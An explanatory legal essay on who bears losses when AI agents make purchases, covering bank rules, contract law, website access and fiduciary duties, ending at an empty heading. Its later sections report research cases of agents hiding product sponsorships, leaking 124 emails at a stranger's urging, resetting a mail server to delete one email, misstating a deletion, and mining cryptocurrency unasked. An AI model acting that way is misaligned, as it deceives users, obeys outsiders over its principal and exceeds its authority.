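A principal usually discovers that an agent misread an instruction only after the money is spent. Suppose the doctor whose shifts change every month asks her agent for a flight to Lisbon, and it buys a $550 non-refundable ticket instead of the $700 refundable one. Her shifts change and the ticket becomes worthless. She can ask her bank to reverse the payment, the airline to cancel the sale, or the company that supplied the agent to compensate her. Under US law she will probably lose against the bank and the airline, even if everyone agrees that the agent misread her. The outcome of a claim against the supplier is much harder to predict.

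### The claim against the bank

The rules depend on how the agent paid. If it used a consumer's bank login or debit card, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its detailed rules, Regulation E, apply. These can limit her loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 if she reports a lost card or password promptly. But a transfer isn't unauthorised if she gave the card or password to whoever made it. According to Mondaq, which publishes law-firm briefings, this applies even when an agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. In the official commentary on Regulation E, the example is a relative or colleague who exceeds the authority given. The consumer is fully liable for that person's transfers until she tells the bank that they are no longer authorised.

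If the doctor tells only the agent on Monday to stop buying flights and it buys one on Tuesday, she bears the loss. If she had also told the bank on Monday, she would have a good claim to get the money back.

It probably wouldn't help her to argue that she never gave her password to anyone because a program isn't a person. Either she gave the password to the company behind the agent, or she made the transfer herself using a tool, and the transfer was authorised in both cases.

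If the agent used the doctor's credit card, the Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z apply instead. They limit her liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a use is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. She has a good case that the agent lacked actual or implied authority, because both depend on what it reasonably understood her to want, and she has bought refundable tickets for ten years. Apparent authority arises when a principal's own conduct gives outsiders reason to believe that someone may act for her. The doctor stored her card with the agent, and the airline received a valid card number with an ordinary order, so the card issuer can argue that the agent had apparent authority regardless of her private instructions to the agent.

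The Truth in Lending Act also lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods or services that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. This helps a shopper if her agent orders boots and the shop sends sandals. It doesn't help the doctor, because the airline supplied the ticket the agent ordered. Mondaq warns that customers who simply dislike an agent's choice will be tempted to describe it as a failed delivery. When such a dispute succeeds, the merchant usually loses the money, and a merchant with too many reversed charges may face penalties or lose its payment processor.

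Firms mostly fall outside these consumer rules. Their payment orders, including wire transfers, come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a password and a code sent to a second device. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the order generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised it. The customer can avoid this by proving that the order didn't come from anyone it had entrusted with payments or anyone who got access through it, but a firm that gave its agent the payment codes can hardly prove that. So if the agent wires $18,000 for laptops when the firm asked for desktops, the bank need only show that it followed the procedure in good faith.

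In most cases, then, the bank never has to work out what the instruction meant. This makes sense for theft, the main problem these laws address. A bank can check a password, but it can't see a customer's conversation with her agent, and it could hardly decide what "a good hotel" means before releasing each payment. Similarly, the parent in the babysitter example, who handed over the credit card, couldn't expect the issuer to refund the amusement park trip on the grounds that "have fun" didn't cover it.

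### What the banks' terms add

Several US banks revised their terms in autumn 2026 to make customers responsible for their agents' mistakes. More reports in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* that Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, called this "a liability transfer". However, much of the liability had already shifted to JPMorgan's customers before the revisions.

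Under the AI agent section of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (version dated 18 March 2026), the bank treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own and has no obligation to investigate whether the agent had authority. It doesn't automatically screen an agent's transactions for "predictability, practicality or appropriateness". The customer is responsible for errors caused by the agent's "incorrect interpretation or implementation of your instructions", even if the misreading was reasonable, and for anything the agent does beyond its authority. A customer who disagrees may have to go to arbitration or a small claims court, unless she opted out of arbitration within 60 days of accepting the agreement.

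According to More, the autumn revision also bars outside tools from using customers' login details at all and took effect on 27 October. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) gives the effective date as 1 January 2027.

Wells Fargo extended a rule that it already applied to people to cover software. The 21 May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) makes a customer who appoints someone to use her account responsible for all of that person's transactions, including those she "did not want or intend". Under new terms that take effect on 24 November, the bank may treat requests sent through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer, according to its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). National Law Review reports that the new section also states that customers use agents at their own risk and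 that the bank has no duty to monitor them.

Citi's terms can also leave the customer with the loss. Citibank's agreement for the L.L.Bean credit card requires the holder to pay for purchases by people she let use the account, even if she didn't intend to be responsible for them. According to More, Citi's revised Online User Agreement lets the bank treat an agent's actions as the customer's own even if the agent misunderstood her. The bank can also treat a stranger's actions as hers if the stranger used a login that leaked from the agent. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* adds that customers face no extra liability when they use Citi's own AI tools, and that Citizens and PNC have made changes like Citi's.

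The clause about leaks looks the easiest to challenge. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that the banks' warnings don't automatically override federal consumer protection. Citi's terms are also subject to applicable law, and consumers can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A clause about misreadings removes little of the doctor's protection, because Regulation E already makes her liable once she has handed over her password. But if a thief steals the password from the agent's supplier, she can argue that the Act still protects her against the thief's transfers, because she didn't give the thief the password.

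Bank of America similarly tells customers that they are responsible for what happens after they share a password. Yet it told CNBC in an October interview that it was limiting agents' access while it developed a way to establish who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises (The Paypers, *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*, 2026). The Paypers also reports that officials believe the law may need clarifying.

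### Retailers and American Express

Target changed its terms in March 2026, before the launch of an assistant that lets customers shop through Google's Gemini. Purchases by an agent that the customer has authorised are "considered transactions authorized by you", and Target doesn't guarantee that the agent will act as the customer intends. Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* also reports that customers can return these purchases under Target's standard policy. For most unwanted goods, the returns policy matters more than the clause about authorisation. A customer who receives a green lamp instead of a blue one can return it without proving what she told the agent. The doctor can't do the same because her ticket is non-refundable.

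According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect AI purchases. Anyone offering this protection has to decide what counts as incorrect. If a customer asks for one self-heating mug and her agent orders 100, the error is obvious. But the doctor's ticket matched every word of her request and was wrong only because of her habits and her job. An insurer of agent errors would have to ask what she meant to assess her claim, which a bank usually doesn't have to do.

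### Whether the purchase binds the buyer

The doctor could instead tell the airline that she never agreed to buy this ticket, but her agent bought it, and contract law generally attributes a program's acts to the person who uses it.

In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without a person's review. Two of these agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or read the terms. The doctor's agent and the airline's booking system can therefore make a binding sale while she is asleep.

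Under the Act, an individual who types 11 instead of 1 while dealing with a seller's program can avoid the contract if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also notify the seller promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. But the Act refers to an error made by the individual, and it isn't clear whether this covers an error by her own agent. The agent may also have passed through a confirmation page, which would have given it a chance to correct the mistake.

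*Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case described by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, shows how hard it can be to undo a mistake between programs. A technical fault stopped Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange from receiving outside prices, and the trading program of B2C2, a customer, switched to a preset price. Other customers' programs had to sell at the best price available on the exchange, which was B2C2's. B2C2 got millions of dollars' worth of bitcoin on terms about 250 times better than the market's.

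Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that human traders would have realised the price was a mistake. The courts ruled against Quoine. Because the programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, the judges looked at what the programmer knew. The programs had done exactly what he wrote them to do. Jonathan Mance dissented in the Court of Appeal. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

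The majority's approach works badly for a language model. Nobody wrote a rule that made the doctor's agent buy a non-refundable ticket, and its developer may not be able to predict what it would buy next time, so a court that looked for the programmer's knowledge of the purchase would find none.

Courts can avoid this problem by treating the program as a tool. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying his ticket, although the airline's terms ruled out refunds after the purchase. The airline argued that the chatbot was legally separate from it and responsible for its own mistakes. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. The decision is weak authority for the doctor's case, because it comes from a small claims tribunal and concerns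 a seller's misleading advice. But if a court also treats her agent as a tool, she will be in the same position as if she had clicked the wrong button herself.

Scholars disagree about how far a vague instruction should commit a user. Gilbert + Tobin describe a proposal by a writer called Oliver that anyone who sets up a program to make contracts is openly offering to accept whatever terms it agrees to. Under this rule, a customer who wanted one mug has to pay for 100 if the program orders 100. Lauren Scholz, a legal scholar, would instead treat the program as a "constructive agent", applying agency law to it without calling it a person. She argues that vague instructions to a program don't express enough intent to support a contractual promise. Her approach protects buyers more than Oliver's, but sellers could rely less on the orders they receive, because a contract could fail over a conversation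 the seller never saw.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) tries to protect both sides in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). As Gilbert + Tobin summarise it, the user isn't liable for an act of her program if she couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that she wouldn't expect it. The rule might cover the 100 mugs if the seller's records showed that she had never bought more than two of anything. It would not cover the doctor's ticket, because airlines routinely sell non-refundable tickets and this airline had no reason to suspect a mistake.

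As people learn more about how agents fail, it becomes harder to call a failure unexpected. Gilbert + Tobin cite a study in which agents shopping for a mobile phone paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget 10% of the time. A user who knew that figure couldn't easily claim that an over-budget phone was unexpected. The model law also has no force until a country enacts it.

### Inheriting the user's permission

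Whether an agent's act counts as its user's act also matters to the owners of the websites the agent visits. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law that makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation.

In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop using its assistant on Amazon, because Amazon had withdrawn its permission and the users' consent wasn't enough. In August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the order aside. The assistant ran in a browser on the user's own computer, and Perplexity didn't communicate directly with Amazon's servers, so the court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help.

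In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary for the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Wu (2026) argues that this reasoning won't last because agents increasingly run on their suppliers' computers. The court left open whether a supplier with more control over its agent could itself count as accessing the site, so the same purchase might be legal if the agent runs on the user's laptop but illegal if it runs in a data centre. Wu proposes that courts presume that an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's permission to enter the site. The site's owner could rebut the presumption by showing that a particular visit served the supplier's own purposes.

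Wu relies partly on agency law, which lets an account holder allow someone else to use her account for a limited purpose. He also cites *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and had only broken a rule about his reasons for using it. Wu argues that a website that objects to a customer's choice of software is likewise objecting only to how she enters, since nobody disputes that she may enter. He adds that a criminal law should give fair warning, and a customer can't be expected to know which computer her agent runs on.

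A website would have to disprove something it can't see, because a site like Amazon receives the agent's clicks but not the user's instruction. Wu replies that the supplier's requests leave traces on the website's servers, and that the website's owner can obtain other evidence in a lawsuit. Server records may expose an agent that buys one book and then copies 10,000 product pages, but a supplier could hide a smaller task of its own among the pages an agent would normally open. The owner also has to start an expensive lawsuit to get the other evidence.

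The presumption isn't the law, either. In a 2016 case about a company that used Facebook accounts with their holders' consent, the Ninth Circuit required Facebook's permission as well. The August ruling did not overrule that decision.

The doctor couldn't use Wu's presumption to get her money back. An agent that buys the wrong ticket is still acting for her, so it would keep her permission to use the airline's site. It might lose that permission if it had visited the site to earn its supplier a commission. Wu also says an agent's rights extend only to the task its user delegated, so it is somewhat unclear whether an agent would keep the permission if it strayed from the task without serving anyone else.

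### The claim against the supplier

According to Mondaq, the dispute between user and bank is largely settled, and the real risk is the dispute between user and supplier. Payment statutes don't resolve disputes with the supplier, so the result depends on contract law, agency principles and the facts of each case. Mondaq gives the example of a connecting flight that meets all the traveller's stated requirements but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that she had implicitly asked for a connection that a passenger could make.

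The doctor would first need to show that the supplier had a legal obligation to her. If its terms resemble Target's and don't guarantee what the agent will do, a simple claim for breach of contract will be difficult. She would then need to show that the agent fell short of whatever standard applies. If a court borrowed the rule for human agents, she would bear the cost of a reasonable misreading of an ambiguous instruction. But she had bought refundable tickets for ten years, which suggests that this misreading wasn't reasonable. Finally, she would need to show that the misreading caused her loss. If the agent showed her the ticket for approval and she confirmed it with her fingerprint, the supplier would argue that the decision was hers.

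A supplier could reduce these disputes by making users read and accept the seller's terms before every purchase. According to Mondaq, this would be effective but would probably make agents less attractive, since people use them to avoid that kind of work.

Mondaq has also published an article on the records that companies should keep for such disputes, including signed mandates and logs of what the agent did. A record is useful only if someone can authenticate it, connect it to the disputed purchase and produce it when a court asks. For the doctor's claim, the important records would be these:

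| What she needs to establish | Useful record | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| What she asked for | Her messages and standing preferences | She and the supplier |
| What the agent knew | A log of the bookings, emails and calendar entries it opened | The supplier |
| What else it could have bought | The fares it found, with their prices and conditions | The supplier, if it saved them |
| What she approved | The approval screen as she saw it | The supplier or the wallet company |
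| That nobody interfered | Login records and any outside text that the agent read | The supplier |

The last row matters because a criminal may have altered the agent's instructions or used another agent that posed as hers. According to the article, such cases can look much like an honest misreading at the start of a dispute but may end very differently.

The company she is suing therefore holds most of the evidence. Visa's rules help a little by requiring suppliers of agents that pay over its network to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep details of each transaction. Following these rules protects a supplier from Visa's fines but doesn't prevent customers from suing it.

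Even a complete log may not settle the doctor's claim. If the log shows that the agent opened her past bookings and still chose the non-refundable ticket, she has strong evidence that it ignored information it had. If the agent never opened them, the court has to decide whether it should have, and the supplier will point out that she never asked it to.

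## Whether software can owe fiduciary duties

A human travel agent who bought the doctor's non-refundable ticket could hardly defend the purchase by saying that she never told him to look at her past bookings. He would owe her fiduciary duties, which bind an agent whether or not the principal mentions them. If the software owed her the same duties, or if somebody owed them on its behalf, her claim would be much stronger. Many legal scholars think software can't owe fiduciary duties, but their reasons differ and don't all lead to the same result.

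### Why the law imposes these duties

A traveller gives an agent her card because she lacks the time or knowledge to book the trip herself. For the same reason, she can't easily check his work. Watching him compare every hotel would take her about as long as comparing them herself.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) brings together several scholars' explanations of fiduciary law that start from this problem. Tamar Frankel observes that an agent is able to use delegated power for more purposes than he is allowed to. For example, the agent could buy his own lunch with the traveller's card, but she handed it over to pay for her holiday.

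The official commentary on the Restatement (Third) of Agency says that the fiduciary principle makes it unnecessary to list everything an agent mustn't do. Without that principle, a traveler would have to forbid her agent from picking a hotel because it pays him, telling the hotel how much she is willing to spend, or selling her passport number, and anything she left off the list would become a loophole. The duty thus fills some of the gaps that any instructions leave.

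Another scholar, Robert Sitkoff, describes deterrence as the core of fiduciary obligation. The traveller doesn't supervise the agent beforehand, but can sue him afterwards. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel compare this to punishing bank robbers instead of searching everyone who enters a bank. An agent who cares only about money will be deterred if

probability of discovery × penalty > gain from the breach.

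If a hotel pays the agent $60 and the traveller finds out one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed $600 to deter the agent. If he only had to hand over the $60, he would lose $6 on average and still profit from the breach.

### The four duties in a holiday booking

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues focus on four duties, though they note that scholars disagree about the exact list.

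| Duty | What the agent must do | A breach in booking the holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act for the principal's benefit, not for itself or anyone else | Chooses a hotel because it pays the agent a commission |
| Care | Show the competence and diligence normal for agents in similar circumstances | Books the flight under her nickname, which doesn't match her passport |
| Obedience | Stay within its authority and follow lawful instructions | Buys the $3,080 package despite her $3,000 limit |
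| Disclosure | Make a reasonable effort to tell her facts that she would want to know | Knows about the airport strike and buys the ticket without mentioning it |

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent must not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business, even if the principal loses nothing. Suppose an agent is booking a week's stay for a traveller. Two equally good hotels cost $130 a night, and one pays the agent a 10% commission, or $91 for the week. If the agent books that hotel and keeps the $91, he breaches his duty, and the traveller doesn't have to prove that the other hotel was better.

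He may keep the money if she consents, but he must first act in good faith and tell her everything that would reasonably affect her judgement. She can consent to a type of transaction as well as a single one, so she could agree in advance to commissions on hotels. A line in the terms of service about "payments from partners" would be a weak basis for consent, because she couldn't learn from it which hotels pay or how much.

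### The argument against software fiduciaries

The argument that software can't owe these duties has five premises:

1. Software isn't a legal person, so it can't have legal duties.
2. Nobody becomes an agent without consenting, and software can't consent.
3. Fiduciary duties restrain an agent's self-interest, and software has no motives to restrain.
4. An agent must be loyal to its principal alone, but software answers to its developer, its deployer and its user at once.
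5. Agents respect their duties because they fear liability, and liability doesn't deter software.

Cheong and colleagues defend most of these premises, as does a related paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*. Kolt gives the fullest account of why deterrence may fail.

People conclude from the argument that software can't owe fiduciary duties that nobody can sue the software for a breach, that it can't be loyal, and that its user has no protection. The example of a guide dog shows that the first conclusion can be true without the other two. Nobody can sue the dog, but it may serve its owner faithfully, and an owner hurt by its bad training may have a claim against the school that trained it.

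### Personhood

The Restatement's commentary says that a program can't be a principal or an agent. Kolt quotes its statement that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them," but points out that the sentence begins with "At present" and that the commentary cites only one article in support, leaving out earlier work that disagreed. The Restatement dates from 2006, long before software could plan a holiday from a one-line message.

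But the premise is about legal status, not ability, so better software doesn't refute it. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that AI agents can't form agreements, hold property or forfeit a licence, and argues that programming an agent to act dutifully doesn't give it a legal duty. This accurately describes current law. If a court ordered the doctor's software to repay her $550, the software would have no money of its own.

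Legislatures could change this. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee, 2025) argues that the law could make AI a legal person, as it once did for business firms, and that AI could then manage a company as a director or officer. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed "non-human corporations". But a bill in Ohio would deny AI systems any form of legal personhood, according to the Institute for Family Studies (2026).

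Legal personhood might achieve less than either side expects. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years the law has recognised non-human persons, including corporations, Hindu idols, rivers and the Islamic endowments called waqfs. All of them have acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may act without such an officeholder, and making the software a legal person wouldn't provide one.

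A company run by software might also be unable to pay damages. Gervais and Nay (2026) say in *The Phantom Agent* that the law of several US states already allows an AI system to operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The company is a legal person, so a traveller who hired it to book her holiday could sue it. But if it had only $40, she could recover no more than that.

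Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, treats personhood as a precondition for putting AI in charge of a firm, because he thinks nothing should run a business unless the law can subject it to duties and hold it accountable. He also suggests that owners write fiduciary duties into a contract with the AI, monitor it closely and keep the power to remove it. Of these safeguards, only the contract requires the AI to be a person, since a firm can already monitor and switch off its purchasing software, which isn't a person.

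Under the Restatement, a principal can ordinarily empower any person to act for her, but that person's duties depend on his own legal capacity. A 12-year-old whose mother sends him to buy train tickets can commit her to the purchase, though a court might not hold him to an adult agent's duties. Similarly, a program that can make a binding purchase for a traveller doesn't necessarily owe her any duties.

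### Consent

An agency relationship also requires the agent to agree to act for the principal. A sceptic would say that when software replies "I'll book that for you", nobody has agreed to act.

One response is that courts judge agreement by outward behaviour. Gervais and Nay give the example of *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later claimed he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, add that the test in agency law is also what a reasonable person would conclude about the relationship.

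This response is only a partial answer. Zehmer was a person who owned a farm and could sell it. The court used its test to interpret his behaviour, and the test can't make software a person. If "I'll book that for you" counts as consent, it must be someone's consent, most obviously that of the company that offered the traveller the software. Gervais and Nay describe a similar approach in the statutes on electronic contracts, where the decision to deploy a program supplies the intent that the program lacks.

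Marks develops this idea furthest in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026). He argues that software can create a fiduciary duty through what it says and the trust it cultivates, but that the deployer owes the duty. A court would look at how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. An agent that tells the traveller "Leave it to me, I'll find the right hotel for you" is more likely to create a duty than one that lists hotels by price.

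Marks contrasts this with an older proposal by Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries". He thinks the proposal failed because platforms lack three things that fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, a real delegation by the user, and a user who is vulnerable because she trusts them. A booking agent comes much closer to meeting these requirements. It has a defined task and the traveller's card, and she relies on it because she can't check every hotel herself.

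Marks also proposes a test for when an AI is doing a fiduciary's work. Ayres and Balkin would hold a company to fiduciary standards in that case, but he thinks they don't say how a court should identify it. His test could be hard to apply because a language model may word its replies differently each time. Two travellers could send the same request, and only one might get the reassuring message that helps to create a duty. A deployer could also try to avoid the duties by having its agent say at the start of every conversation that it is only a search tool. Marks would not let companies disclaim the duties in standard terms of service, but a warning that users see every time is harder to dismiss.

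### Duties without motives

According to Cheong and colleagues, agency law exists because people are not naturally loyal. The law has to stop a human agent from putting his income and career ahead of his principal, but software has no income or career to protect. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue self-interest, and argues that their failures often come from incompetence. For example, a chief executive may enrich himself at the shareholders' expense, but an AI customer service agent that misstates a company's policy may be facing an unfamiliar question.

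However, software with no motives of its own can still act against its user, because a company's instructions can make its recommendations serve the company's interests. Cheong and colleagues describe tests of 23 language models in which most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship, although they gained nothing by it.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law can regulate such behaviour without establishing that software has a mind. It can ascribe intentions to a program, for example by presuming that it intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it can ignore intentions and compare the conduct with an external standard. Negligence law already compares conduct with that of a reasonable person, and fiduciary law imposes an even higher standard. Ayres and Balkin also think nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent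 with software, so a company that uses AI to advise clients should owe them the highest care if a human adviser would.

Ayres and Balkin explain why the law sometimes considers what a person was thinking. In some speech cases, for instance, a purely objective standard might frighten people out of saying things they have a right to say. Software has no such freedom to protect. The argument is persuasive, but they work through only two applications, defamation and copyright. They don't explain what the highest standard of care would require of an AI booking agent, such as whether it should read ten years of receipts before buying a ticket.

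The commission rule also fits software awkwardly. If an AI agent steers the traveller to the hotel that pays 10%, the deployer receives the $91, not the agent, so a rule against taking benefits makes more sense if it applies to the deployer.

### Judging loyalty by conduct

Li (2024), in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, goes further than Ayres and Balkin and would assign fiduciary responsibilities to AI itself when it can make human-like decisions. Her examples are AI board members, robotic advisers and healthcare providers. This would require a way to tell whether a machine was loyal.

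An AI agent's conduct can provide much of the evidence about whether it is loyal. For example, a tester could give a booking agent 1,000 requests to choose between two hotels, then repeat them, changing only that Hotel A now pays a commission. If the agent chooses Hotel A 500 times without the commission and 680 times with it, the commission changed at least 180 of its choices. The duty of loyalty forbids choosing a hotel because of a commission, and the test detects this without any theory of what goes on inside the model. The same test wouldn't work on a human travel agent, who would soon notice the repeated requests.

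The test is weak evidence about any one booking. Of the 680 travellers the agent sent to Hotel A, about 500 would have stayed there anyway, so the chance that the commission changed a particular traveller's hotel is roughly one in four. This is a good reason to keep the rule that she doesn't have to prove she was worse off. An agent that passes the test on hotels may still fail it on car hire, and an update to the model could change the result.

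### Answering to several parties at once

Agency law assumes that one principal instructs one agent. Cheong and colleagues argue that an AI agent doesn't fit this pattern, because the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds the agent and the user all shape the agent's behaviour. The user can't see most of the instructions. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that an agent can give the user undivided loyalty only by overriding its safety rules, which would make it what other scholars call an "AI henchman", an agent that carries out even illegal orders.

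But agency law has never required that kind of loyalty, since an agent has to follow only lawful instructions. A human travel agent obeys his employer's rules, the law and perhaps a professional code, and can still be loyal to his customer. A developer's rule against buying forged passports doesn't conflict with any duty an AI agent might owe the traveller, but a deployer's instruction to favour hotels that pay a commission does.

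The Restatement also allows an agent to act for both sides of a deal if he is honest with each, treats them fairly and tells each that he is acting for the other. If the deployer told the traveller plainly that its software also worked for the hotels, she could decide whether to use it. But the deployer's instructions are usually hidden, and she can't agree to a conflict of interest she doesn't know about.

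*Agents Aren't Agents* considers whether the software could be a subagent, someone whom an agent appoints to help with the principal's business. Its example is a fictitious literary agency, LitAI, that represents new authors and has AI agents pitch their books to publishers. The paper rejects treating the software as a subagent because a subagent has to be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's. The software can't be liable, and whether it puts the author first depends on instructions that LitAI could change. The paper's preferred alternative is to treat LitAI as the agent, responsible for everything the software does.

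Outsiders can also redirect an AI agent. It processes its user's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of text, and may act on either. Cheong and colleagues describe one case in which agents disclosed 124 emails, some containing bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner claimed the matter was urgent. In another, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner before following a stranger's request, but complied without doing so. In both cases, the agents failed to protect their owner, who was their only legitimate principal.

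### Falling short of a duty

Cheong and colleagues give similar evidence about the other duties. For care, they describe an agent that reset an entire mail server to delete one email. For obedience, they cite tests in which models missed more instructions as tasks grew longer or more complex. For disclosure, they describe an agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names, when it had removed them from a file but still had them in its current session.

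Computing costs make disclosure particularly difficult because they are hard to predict. A builder can usually estimate what a renovation will cost, but Cheong and colleagues cite research in which the same model used up to 30 times as many tokens on one attempt at a coding task as on another. Models also tended to underestimate their use in advance. If one attempt costs $2 and the next $60, the agent can't give its principal a useful estimate of what she will pay.

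These failures are a good reason not to trust software with large sums, but they don't prove that it can't owe a duty, because someone can owe a duty and still perform it badly. A travel agent who carelessly keeps booking the wrong dates still owes his customers a duty of care, which is why they can sue him.

The failures may also be temporary. In the payment tests by Chen and colleagues, the best models made almost no payment or budget errors. The title *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* leaves open the possibility that they will improve.

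Cheong and colleagues raise a more lasting problem, which is that AI agents have no professional standard of care. Courts judge a surgeon or an estate agent against standards that licensing exams, professional codes and past lawsuits have built up over decades. A court can't work out from a high benchmark score what counts as careful behaviour. Ayres and Balkin's rule against lighter duties offers a starting point, because a court could ask what a competent human would have done. But that comparison works badly where software can do far more than a person, such as searching the traveller's whole inbox in a minute.

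### Whether liability can deter

The law has three main ways to control agents, and Kolt doubts that any of them transfers easily to software. The first is to give the agent an incentive, such as a share of the profits, but software doesn't value money. Kolt quotes a warning from Matthew Oliver, who would bind users to whatever their programs agree to, that training software to value money would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. For example, a booking agent that kept 5% of everything it saved from a $3,000 budget would have a reason to put the traveller in a hostel.

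AI agents can work too fast, and at too large a scale, for people to monitor. If an agent compares 1,000 fares in a minute, a person who spent ten seconds checking each would need nearly three hours, and the traveller would have saved no time by delegating. A second AI agent could do the checking, but Kolt notes that it could fail in the same ways. Software can, however, keep a complete log and repeat a task under different conditions, which no human agent can do. Testing a sample of bookings may therefore be fairly easy even if monitoring every one is impractical.

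A third difficulty is enforcement. A human agent may fear dismissal, damages or a ruined reputation, but an AI agent has no savings or career to lose. Switching it off prevents further mistakes but can be costly for a business that depends on it.

The premise that liability doesn't deter software is therefore convincing, but liability can still deter the people and companies responsible for it. Ayres and Balkin argue that these are the real parties in interest, and that the law should make them bear the cost of the risks they create. A deployer that has to pay $600 for every hidden commission has a good reason to remove the instruction that produces these commissions. Kolt also wants to divide liability among those who design, operate and use AI agents.

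Cheong and colleagues reply that the responsible company may be hard to identify. A bad booking might be due to the model's training data, the deployer's instructions or another firm's tool. Without the internal records, an outsider can't tell whether someone tested too little, knowingly took a risk or accepted one harm to prevent a worse one. This is a serious obstacle when an agent makes a mistake, but a smaller one for commissions, because somebody received the money.

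Cheong and colleagues also doubt that courts could adapt the rule that makes employers liable for what their employees do in the course of their work. Courts ask whether an employee was doing the job or pursuing something personal, and software has no personal life. But this could make the rule easier to apply. Under the Restatement, an act falls outside the job if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee didn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. If software has no purposes of its own, nearly everything it does would count as part of the job. An agent that mined cryptocurrency without instructions, as ROME's developers reported theirs did, would still be a hard case.

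Fiduciary duties have uses besides deterrence. A court can order someone to hand over a secret commission even if the threat of liability deterred no one. The duties also guide the interpretation of instructions, as DeMott emphasises in her work on agency law.

### Which premises support which conclusions

The five premises offer very uneven support for the three conclusions.

| Premise | Nobody can sue the software | The software can't be loyal | The user has no protection |
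|---|---|---|---|
| It isn't a legal person | Yes, under current law | No | No |
| It can't consent | Partly, because consent is needed for agency | No | Only if no company has consented either |
| It has no motives | No | No, though its loyalty would have to consist in conduct | No |
| It answers to several parties | No | Yes, where their interests conflict with the user's | No, but she may struggle to identify who is responsible |
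| Liability doesn't deter it | No, but a lawsuit would achieve little | No, though it removes one reason to expect loyalty | Only if liability can't reach a company |

The conclusion that nobody can sue the software is secure for now, almost entirely because software isn't a legal person. The claim that software can't be loyal is much weaker. An agent can't be loyal while under its deployer's instruction to favour certain hotels, but the deployer can withdraw that instruction, and a tester can check whether the agent's choices change.

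The premises don't establish that the user has no protection, because someone else may owe her a duty. Gervais and Nay allow for this by distinguishing whether something is a legal person from whom the law attributes its conduct to. A company may be responsible for what its software does even though the software itself bears no responsibility, and several proposals would bind companies in this way.

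The Restatement's comment about instruments could still hurt the user, because a mistake by the traveller's instrument looks like her own mistake. But the deployer also used the software, to provide a service she may have paid for. A court that treats only the traveller as the user will probably leave her with the loss, but if it also counts the deployer as a user, it can consider what the deployer owed her. A traveller who downloads a free agent, runs it on her own laptop and writes all its instructions is much closer to being its only user, and may have nobody else to sue.

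## Placing the duties on companies or building them into agents

Most people use an AI agent that a company trains, hosts and updates. Legislators could make that company the fiduciary, since it has money and can obey a court order, though someone who runs free agent software on her own laptop may still have nobody to sue. Developers can also design agents to behave as a good fiduciary would, whether or not anyone owes a legal duty. The two approaches can be used together, so that good design makes a bad booking less likely and a legal duty gives a traveller a claim if one still happens.

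### The Stanford proposal

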